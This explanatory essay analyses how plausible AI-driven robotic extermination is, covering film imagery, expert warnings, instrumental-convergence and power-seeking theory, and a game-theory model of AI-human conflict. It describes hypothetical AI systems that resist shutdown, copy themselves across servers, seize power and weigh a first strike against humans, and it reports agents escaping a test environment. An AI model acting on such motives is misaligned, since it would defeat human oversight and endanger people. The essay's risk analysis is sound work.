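# Robotic extermination by AI: how plausible the killer-drone scenario is and how it compares with accounts of losing control

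## What the scenario claims

The robotic extermination scenario is a hypothetical one in which an artificial intelligence (AI) sets out to kill every human being, mainly with drones or other robots. Most people know it from films. In the simplest version, a company or government builds a very capable AI system, which concludes that humans must be eliminated. It takes over armed drones, or the factories that make them, and uses the drones to kill people until nobody is left and the machines continue on their own.

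Told at that speed it sounds like a single event. It is really four claims, and any one of them could be false while the other three were true:

1. Aim: the AI pursues the death of all humans, either for its own sake or because something else it pursues seems to require it.
2. Command: the AI controls enough weapons to attempt this, and keeps control while people try to take it back.
3. Reach: those weapons can find and kill everyone, including people in remote, sheltered or hidden places.
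4. Independence: the machines can keep themselves powered, repaired and supplied as the people who used to do that work die.

A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, drew up a similar list when it studied whether AI could cause human extinction by any means. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep going without human support. Three of these requirements correspond to aim, command and independence. Persuasion is part of command here, since talking people into handing over weapons is one way of getting them. Reach is not on the list, but the team started with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and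 dispersed for an AI to wipe out.

How long the machines would have to run independently depends on the AI's aim. An AI whose only goal was human extinction would need them to run until the last person died, while one that killed people so it could pursue some further project would need them for as long as that project lasted.

Because the scenario needs all four claims, its probability is a product:

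P(scenario) = P(aim) × P(command | aim) × P(reach | aim and command) × P(independence | aim, command and reach)

The vertical bar means "given that". If each term were 70 percent, the whole would be about 24 percent. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. The claims are probably correlated, because an AI capable enough to seize an army's drones is more likely than a weaker one to be able to run a drone factory. Multiplying four probabilities guessed in isolation would therefore probably give too low a figure.

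For the scenario to happen, people must also fail repeatedly to prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an illustrative sequence of six failures, those of technical alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intended), evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. In the drone story, developers train a system with a murderous goal, tests miss it, an army cannot keep the system away from its weapons, and governments let this go on. Soldiers and engineers can then neither switch the machines off nor shoot them down, and survivors can neither hide nor regroup. Each of these failures needs separate evidence.

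Any one barrier would prevent this scenario if it held, but several barriers can fail for the same reason. If the government that ought to regulate the system is also racing to arm it, governance and containment may fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that blocking one route to catastrophe does not settle the overall risk until someone has examined the others.

### The machines in the story

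The scenario needs an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. A simple chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent told to cut a warehouse's electricity bill might read the meter data, write a program to change when power is used, run it, check the result and try again, with nobody approving each step.

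Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. The known cases are often mundane. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but wasn't the one its trainers intended. A mismatch can also arise when developers set a target that is a poor stand-in for what they want. In another experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often.

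Neither failure involves hostility, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an AI catastrophe would not require any. The extermination story is narrower than the risks they have in mind because it requires an AI that pursues people's deaths, whether or not anything like hatred motivates it.

The motive could instead be an instrumental goal, meaning something a system pursues because it helps with many other goals. People with very different plans all find money useful, for example. For an AI, the usual candidates are more resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action. A system whose only assignment was to prove theorems might do better with more computers, and could prove nothing if someone switched it off. Whether a given system would act on such considerations depends on how it works and on the constraints around it; Sienicki and Sienicki stress that not every capable AI must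 seek power or resist intervention. In the extermination scenario, killing everyone could itself be instrumental, because it would ensure that no one could switch the system off.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. A drone that searches an area and strikes whatever matches its target profile is autonomous in this sense, but one that a pilot steers by video link is not. This kind of autonomy doesn't require a mind. The software may be a narrow program that can only recognise vehicles, so autonomous weapons could be widespread even if no AI had aims of its own. An AI with terrible aims might also have no weapons.

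In a drone swarm, many drones coordinate with one another instead of each being steered by a person. The Nation (2024) describes the version some American strategists favour, in which scores or hundreds of uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles share data about the battlefield and change tactics together. Officers could still command such a swarm by choosing its mission and recalling it, whereas the extermination scenario requires an AI to be in command.

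### Five outcomes that come apart

In public debate about AI, people often use "doom" for very different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, written during the debate of September 2026, notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Five terms need to be kept separate here.

Extinction means the death of every human, or of so many that the species cannot recover. A standard example is a repeat of the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs, though some scholars think a few human populations would survive even that. Sienicki and Sienicki use a stricter definition, that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Killing nearly everyone is not enough under either definition. According to Scientific American, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than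 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

A global catastrophe kills very many people across several regions but leaves the species alive. There is no agreed threshold, though some authors set it at one million deaths. Suppose two alliances send swarms of autonomous weapons against each other's cities and kill five million people. That would be among the worst events in history, but more than 99.9 percent of humanity would survive. Writers on military AI often discuss catastrophes of this scale. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, discuss whether swarms of lethal autonomous weapons could contribute to one. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, whose title uses a popular name for small killer drones, lists conditions under which such weapons could become a global catastrophic risk and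 treats whether they threaten humanity's existence as a further question.

The link between the two outcomes can be put as a small formula, adapted from Sienicki and Sienicki:

P(extinction through a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction if the catastrophe happens. Evidence that drones are getting cheaper and deadlier is mostly relevant to the first factor, the probability of the catastrophe. It is relevant to Q only to the extent that the same drones could also hunt down the survivors, which is the claim about reach.

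An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, whether or not they kill anyone. For example, they could seize the world's armies, banks and power stations but leave people living in their towns, with no say in anything that matters. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and excludes power they gain through trade with humans in which they largely keep their side of the deal. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would, in expectation, kill about half of the people alive at the time, and that it would have about a 25 percent chance of causing literal extinction. These figures deserve little weight because they come from self-described low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Still, Greenblatt takes takeover seriously and considers extinction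 a separate and much less likely outcome. The extinction estimate includes any extinction that takeover causes within 300 years, so it isn't limited to the swift massacre shown in films.

Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to steer their future, either suddenly, in a takeover, or gradually. As an example of the gradual kind, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firms that each replace human managers with AI decision-makers to avoid losing money, until people no longer manage the economy. No one in this example plans to surrender authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes: domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over humans; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get things worth having; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in determining humanity's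 future. People could be healthy and prosperous while disenfranchised.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. A small example would be an agent that copies itself onto servers in a dozen countries and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down, even if it does nothing worse than use electricity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, where a system's own behaviour undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily that their oversight stops working. Definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. Under that report's definition, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict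 or steer a system's behaviour. An erratic system that someone could still unplug might meet only the second definition.

The five outcomes can overlap, and the extermination scenario, if it ran to the end, would involve nearly all of them, but any one of them could occur without it. For example, the war between the two alliances is a global catastrophe, but human commanders may be in charge throughout. The runaway agent is out of control but has no power over anyone.

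### Could it, would it, and is it the likeliest way?

Arguments about killer drones often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions. The questions are whether an AI could exterminate humanity with robots if it tried, whether it would try, and whether this is the most likely way for AI to cause a catastrophe.

Whether an AI "could" do this depends on what the system is able to do, what it has access to, and what stands in its way. Vermeer's team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Command, reach and independence all fall under "could".

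"Would" is about the system's aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction in describing loss of control, which requires a combination of sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Capabilities and opportunity determine whether a system could cause harm, while propensity bears on whether it would. Evidence that a system could cause harm is easily mistaken for evidence that it would, and vice versa. Film of a hundred drones flying in formation, for example, is evidence of capability but not of propensity. The same report recounts how an early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. That output is at most evidence about propensity, and doesn't show that the chatbot could carry out a drone attack. According to the report, it remains unclear whether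 such incidents foreshadow more harmful behaviour.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. The objection that a machine has no reason to hate people concerns whether an AI would kill them, and it is incomplete because an AI might do so without hatred, as a means to another goal. Pointing out that drone batteries run flat addresses whether an AI could kill everyone. Someone who accepts either objection may still be wrong to conclude that AI is safe.

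That conclusion depends on the comparison with other dangers. Even if an AI aimed to kill everyone and could do so with drones, it might have a quicker or surer method. And if the drone scenario proved impossible, the other ways AI might cause a disaster would remain just as likely. Axios reports that experts generally worry about two broad paths, people weaponising very powerful AI and people losing control of it, and neither requires robots. The ranking of dangers also has to be argued separately for each outcome, because drones might rank fairly high among the ways AI could contribute to a million deaths and much lower among the ways it could end the species, or the reverse.

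The next section covers where the image of the killer robot comes from and how it affects people's judgement of the risk. The sections after it discuss aim, command, reach and independence, in that order. The later ones compare the scenario with extinction by other weapons and with the ways researchers think people could lose control of AI.

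## Where the image of the killer robot comes from and how it affects judgement

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek in which robots exterminate humanity. He took it from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. In the play, a factory makes robots out of artificial flesh, not metal, and sells them as cheap workers, and governments buy them as soldiers. A scientist at the factory makes some of them more like people. They come to regard humans as parasites and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Čapek's robots have the aim, the weapons and the reach to exterminate humanity, but they lack independence, because the formula for making them has burned and they cannot make more.

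In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a computer takes over the world without using a robot army or wiping out humanity. The United States puts its nuclear missiles under the control of Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain, so that nobody can start a war in a panic. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and the two begin to communicate. When the governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles to make them restore it. Colossus then announces that it will rule, and promises an end to war in return for obedience. It is doing the job it was built for, but far more thoroughly than anyone intended. It works through people, who obey because it can destroy their cities.

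*The Terminator* (1984) again showed the threat as a robot. In the film, Skynet, a computer network that runs American defences, comes to see all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war. In *Terminator 2* (1991), it does so because its operators try to switch it off when it becomes self-aware. It fires missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America. Flying and humanoid machines then hunt the survivors. Even in the best-known robot film, then, missiles do most of the killing. Similarly, in one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, biological weapons kill almost everyone and drones kill the survivors (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). Neither story is strictly a robotic extermination scenario, because robots are not the main weapon.

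The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) replaced the humanoid robot and the rebellious computer with small drones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, and campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting on weapons in Geneva. In the film, a company's chief executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that can recognise faces. Unknown attackers later release swarms of these drones, which kill American politicians and then student activists. The drones are autonomous weapons, but people choose the victims for political reasons. The film warns that murder could become cheap and hard to trace.

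Many campaigners against autonomous weapons dislike the comparison with the Terminator. AFP's *Will AI really destroy humanity?* (2023) calls the Terminator "a seductive image, particularly for the media". It quotes a 2021 report by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons, that called the concept "unlikely to become a reality in the coming decades if ever at all". The coalition's own name draws on the image, but it has a practical reason to reject the comparison, because a government that pictures killer robots as cyborgs from the future can put off regulating the drones it is buying now. The coalition does consider it an existential risk to let machines make life-and-death decisions. Kerstin Dautenhahn, a robotics researcher at the University of Waterloo, played down even that fear, telling AFP that robots "are not evil", although programmers could make them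 do evil things.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced his resignation on the social network X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Many summaries made his charge broader than it was. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure it operates under, but did not say it was fake.

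He described a danger in software. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes him on coming systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, was a little more restrained. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better alignment, after which "most people could die". That would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily extinction.

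Little of this was new, but it reached a much larger audience than earlier warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million in 48 hours. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

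Lichtenberg offers two explanations, which could both be true. One is that the public was already angry with the industry. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. The other is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views are not evidence of either hysteria or Coxon being right.

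The most relevant criticism of the former Anthropic researcher is that he was vague. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objects that he offered no proof and no examples of wrongdoing that regulators could act on, though she thinks the warning had value. He did not seem to be seeking financial gain, as he told Axios in its *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested. But he had not explained how AI would kill people, and he later said he needed to get better at this. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he wrote in a post that the Associated Press (AP) quoted in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an explainer carried by ABC News.

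### What the explainers said would do the killing

News organisations tried to supply the missing mechanism. The three lists below appeared within weeks of the resignation.

| Explainer | Means of killing or collapse | Drones or robots? |
|---|---|---|
| AP, on ABC News | Nuclear war; an engineered disease; the conversion of the Earth into paper clip factories | Not in its opening list of scenarios, but robots appear in the photograph |
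| Axios | Biological, chemical or other weapons; a cyberattack on infrastructure; centralised power that brings down civilisation | No |
| Toby Walsh | Something unforeseeable; conversion into paperclips; an engineered pandemic; nuclear war; social disruption through misinformation | Not among the five headings |

In the Scripps News explainer *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) wrote that people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. The accompanying picture showed an AI and a human reaching out to each other.

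Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote the longest of the three lists. He says in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* that he ordered his five scenarios from vaguest to most precise, which he thinks is also the order from least to most probable.

Walsh's first scenario is that we will never know, because a person can no more predict the methods of a superintelligence than a dog can imagine thermonuclear war. He finds this argument annoying and offers the reassurance that superintelligence may still be some distance away, though he admits that AI's recent success with one of the hardest problems in mathematics might leave readers less optimistic. The argument also counts against predictions of killer drones, since people who can't foresee the method have no grounds for naming drones.

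The second comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns all available matter into paperclips, including people, without hating anyone. Walsh replies that this confuses intelligence with power, because factories on that scale would need planning permission, opponents would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings power. It is much weaker against an AI that hides what it is building or already controls the officials who issue permits, so the strength of the reply depends largely on how an AI might gain power.

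The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises Walsh's more concrete scenarios. On pandemics, he notes that Stanford researchers have used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, but argues that highly transmissible viruses tend to be less lethal because a virus that kills too fast has less opportunity to spread. On nuclear war, he worries about AI getting into command systems and about AI-generated false intelligence pushing armed forces into a terrible decision. He says that isolating a network from the internet does not make it safe, citing Stuxnet, a computer worm that reached Iranian centrifuges on a USB drive. The summary also mentions social disruption through misinformation, which requires no weapon.

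None of the three articles includes an army of robots in its list of ways AI might kill everyone, though three articles are a small sample and journalists tend to draw on the same experts. According to ABC News, many researchers worry less about AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity than about people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. That scenario is closer to *Slaughterbots* than to *The Terminator*, although the weapons are different.

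Some articles about AI risk are illustrated with robots even when the text is about something else. AP illustrated its explainer with a worker walking past robots at a trade fair in Beijing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which calls extinction by AI a fantasy, has a still from *Terminator 2* at the top. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, but the picture under the headline is an AI-generated image of a robot staring at knives. Picture editors have few alternatives, since a program copying itself between servers is hard to photograph. Still, a reader who only skims sees a robot above an article about viruses, or above one arguing that there is nothing of the kind to fear.

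### What the image does to judgement

Some people equated AI with robots before the current chatbots appeared. For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. When asked what AI was, 42 percent gave a plausible definition and 25 percent thought it meant robots. Of eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful, only the two in which AI makes life easier or extends it produced more excitement than concern. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because hundreds of millions of people have since used AI that has no body. It also couldn't show that films caused the confusion, because it didn't compare people who had seen them with people who hadn't.

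The most common criticism of the killer-robot image is that it makes a serious subject look silly. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher and member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told AP that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". The technology critic Paris Marx, quoted by Wennerberg, calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline". On the political right, Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, calls Skynet the "cinematic" danger that is easy to sell, and worries more about totalitarian control of information.

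This is a weak argument about the risk itself. A resemblance to a film may help explain why a belief spread, but whether the belief is true depends on the systems. The RAND team whose work Vermeer described also started out sceptical. In Scientific American he says that they "swallowed our AI skepticism" and examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change in detail, though not robots. That is a better response to a cliché than laughing at it. The charge is more plausible as a claim about psychology, since people who hear "killer robots" may well stop listening. The events of September suggest this effect has limits, though, because senators and millions of others did pay attention.

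A second criticism, made in Jacobin, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, includes "AI war machines" among the things that talk of the apocalypse lets people ignore. If she is right, the image of the killer robot distracts people from real armed machines.

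Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried respondents much more throughout.

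That is good evidence against individuals having a fixed amount of worry to share out. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of newspapers or parliaments, which have limited space and time. The experiments also varied the message about extinction, not whether the picture included a robot. Events in autumn 2026 loosely fit the finding. Opposition to data centres was already high when Coxon's post spread, and Lichtenberg thinks this opposition prepared the audience for his warning.

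Polls also suggest that most people's worries about AI concern more familiar problems than a robot uprising. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 77 percent feared that AI could stir up political chaos and 71 percent that it would put too many people out of work permanently. Asked whether the government should ever use AI to choose the target of a military strike, 48 percent said never and 24 percent said it should be allowed. But people can object to AI in weapons without expecting a robot uprising. None of these questions asked how respondents thought AI might end humanity, so we can't tell from the answers how many of them picture robots doing it.

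The idea behind the image also has defenders. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later joined Anthropic, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with roughly human abilities could threaten civilisation through their numbers. He reasoned that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies would not need bodies at the start, because they could earn money and recruit human allies. Apart from the lack of robot bodies at the start, this is recognisably the conflict in the Terminator films, in which people face a large, coordinated opponent that they built and cannot switch off.

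The films are a poor guide to what an attack would look like but a better one to who might be in command. Skynet and Colossus are both software that somebody connected to weapons, and that is a useful lesson for viewers. Those who focus on the robots' red eyes instead will look for danger in the wrong place, and may be alarmed by a dancing robot while ignoring an agent with the password to a server. Some of the public seems to have understood the distinction. Forlini thinks one reason for the alarm in September was the news that OpenAI's agents, with no robot involved, had escaped a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

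The films may mislead people most about motive. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argues that we imagine AI rising up because we attribute to it human emotions and drives that machines do not have. This objection is sound for robots that resent their makers, as Čapek's do, but weaker for Skynet, which attacks to avoid being switched off. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also describes a threat that does not depend on resentment. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his view that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if no bad actor is involved.

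## Whether an AI would aim to kill everyone

There are four main reasons why an AI might kill people on a large scale, and films and researchers favour different ones.

The robots in *R.U.R.* act out of hatred and would want people dead even if they gained nothing else by it. Researchers who take extinction seriously rarely rely on this motive.

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet kills people to stop them from switching it off. Hinton's remark about subgoals describes the same motive, and most of the theory discussed below concerns it.

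An AI might also be indifferent to people and kill them as a side effect of some other project, with Bostrom's paperclip machine as the standard example. Indifference could cause extinction, but it doesn't fit the killer-drone scenario well. An AI that covered the world's farmland with factories would starve nearly everyone without aiming to, and it would have no reason to send a drone into a cave after the last survivors. If the survivors blew up a factory, though, they would become an obstacle, and the AI would then have a reason to kill them.

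Finally, a person might order an AI to kill. An AI that obeyed would not need any aim of its own. The important question is then who could give such an order, which the next section covers.

In the popular story, an AI usually kills people because it hates them or because they are in its way. Researchers mostly defend the second motive, along with indifference to people. If the film version came true for a reason that researchers take seriously, it would therefore be because people were in the AI's way.

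### The argument from instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) gave the classic explanation of why a machine with a harmless job would resist shutdown. A system that seeks a goal has reason to improve itself, because a better version would achieve more. He expects self-improving systems to express their goals as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. He argues that almost all of them will protect that formula from changes, since a version with a different formula would work towards something else. They will also protect themselves from damage and gather resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

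According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, the argument rests on John von Neumann's economic theory of rational choice, and Bostrom later defended a version of the argument under the name "instrumental convergence". He argued that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue the same instrumental goals.

It takes five steps to get from a harmless goal to the death of everyone:

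1. The AI pursues some goal over a long period and chooses its actions for their effect on that goal.
2. Staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and having more resources would all help.
3. The AI is capable enough to work this out, and nothing in its design or training stops it from acting accordingly.
4. People stand in the way, because they can shut it down or alter it, or because they use resources it could use.
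5. Killing everyone is a better way to deal with them than anything else the AI could do.

The paperclip machine goes through all five steps. It can't make paperclips when it is off, and it would make fewer if someone reprogrammed it to make staples. Its owners would object if it started taking their property for metal. The example makes the last step look easy because the machine's only goal has no upper limit, so one more paperclip outweighs any number of lives. A machine with a goal of only a thousand paperclips would have much less to gain from killing anyone. Today's language models don't have a single unlimited goal. They learn a mixture of habits from human writing and later training, and how far that mixture resembles a goal is an open question.

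Some critics reject the argument as a whole. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, attributes to Omohundro the claim that for goal-seeking systems the ends will always justify the means, so anything in their way is under threat. His own claim is weaker, because he allows that designers can counteract a drive. The experiments described below partly address whether they can do so reliably.

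Cashmore's objection that we project human drives onto machines weakens the claim that an AI would kill people out of hatred more than the claim that it would kill them because they obstruct its goals. People fear death and compete for status because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and no chatbot has that history. But a chess program protects its king without fear, because losing the king loses the game. Cashmore also concedes that an organism can survive without consciously wanting to, and that an unfeeling system which rewrote its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency towards self-preservation.

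### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Even sympathetic researchers saw that the argument needed firmer foundations. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call it intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to turn it into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to find out whether the worry is more than a projection of human instincts.

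The model represents the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. A state gives the agent power if an optimal agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

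A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and settle permanently in a library or a workshop. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the best policy is to stay on. If there were 99 places to settle instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one of every hundred assignments.

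Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose one choice leads to a set of lasting outcomes that includes a copy of everything the other choice offers. Then, for any assignment of rewards to outcomes, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single dead end, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's real score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the minimum share of rearrangements that favour the larger set from half to three-quarters in a toy environment, and suggests that the share in Pac-Man may be far higher.

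So the tendency does not depend on human-like feelings. It does depend on several assumptions that real systems may not meet:

- The agent behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real trained systems rarely do, although they expect their main conclusions to carry over.
- The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared mainly about the next five minutes might not mind being off afterwards.
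- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Developers do not pick rewards at random, and they usually try to choose good ones, though they may fail.

The theorem is also far from supporting a prediction of extermination, because it does not cover effects on other people. Keeping options open is a very mild kind of power, which Pac-Man has whenever he runs away from a ghost. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

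Two philosophers have made similar points. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires and found that they would lean towards preserving their desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open later. He did not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the case for catastrophe gets weak support at best. David Thorstad argues that the leading power-seeking theorems do not show that AI systems are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity. Neither objection rules out such an AI, but both imply that the case for expecting one must rest on evidence about the systems companies actually build.

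### Why killing would have to beat the alternatives

Even if an AI resists shutdown and wants more resources, it could hide, copy itself elsewhere, bargain, make itself indispensable, or take control without killing anybody. It would have reason to exterminate people only if that served its goals better than all of these alternatives.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) treats the choice of whether to attack as a game between humans and a misaligned AI that can reason strategically and is powerful enough to have some chance of winning. Each side can either attack the other or ignore it and pursue its own goals. Under current law the AI is its developer's property, so the developer may delete it at will, and governments would help the developer if the AI resisted.

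| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

The numbers are illustrative scores, and higher is better. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

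The result depends on the assumptions behind the scores. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner takes what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of it, that striking is better than waiting to be struck, and that a war does more damage when both sides attack than when only one does. These assumptions seem reasonable for two hostile armies, but it is less clear whether they describe a company and its software. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other standard games might fit the situation.

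The meaning of "attack" matters even more for the drone story. In the game, humans attack by shutting down or retraining the AI, and the AI attacks by stopping people from pursuing their goals. The AI has reason to make this permanent, because a partly defeated opponent can regroup. Killing everyone would do that, but so would locking people out of every army, bank and government. The game is therefore an argument that an AI would take over. For it to be an argument that the AI would kill everyone, people would have to remain dangerous after losing all their power, or take more resources to contain than to kill.

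Promising never to delete the AI might prevent the conflict, but such a deal is fragile. Salib and Goldstein model a law that lets people keep profiting from an AI's work as long as they treat it less badly. The AI then scores 1,500 by obeying, which is better than it would do by fighting, and humans score 3,500. No such arrangement could work if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would need at least 1,000 to prefer obedience to war, and humans would need at least 3,000 to prefer the deal to leaving the AI alone, which adds up to more than the 3,999 available. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

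They put more hope in trade. If AI systems could own property and enforce contracts, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and both sides would gain. In their model each exchange is worth 3 points to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges peace is worth more than the 5,000 points from a successful surprise attack. This assumes that later exchanges count as much as earlier ones. They write that discounting the future would generally only mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange counted 0.1 percent less than the one before, their total value would never exceed 3,000 points.

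Trade also doesn't remove the fear of being attacked first. Let *V* be the value of lasting trade to the AI and *p* the probability, as the AI sees it, that humans are about to attack. On the scores above, a first strike pays when

5,000 − 4,000*p* > *V*(1 − *p*)

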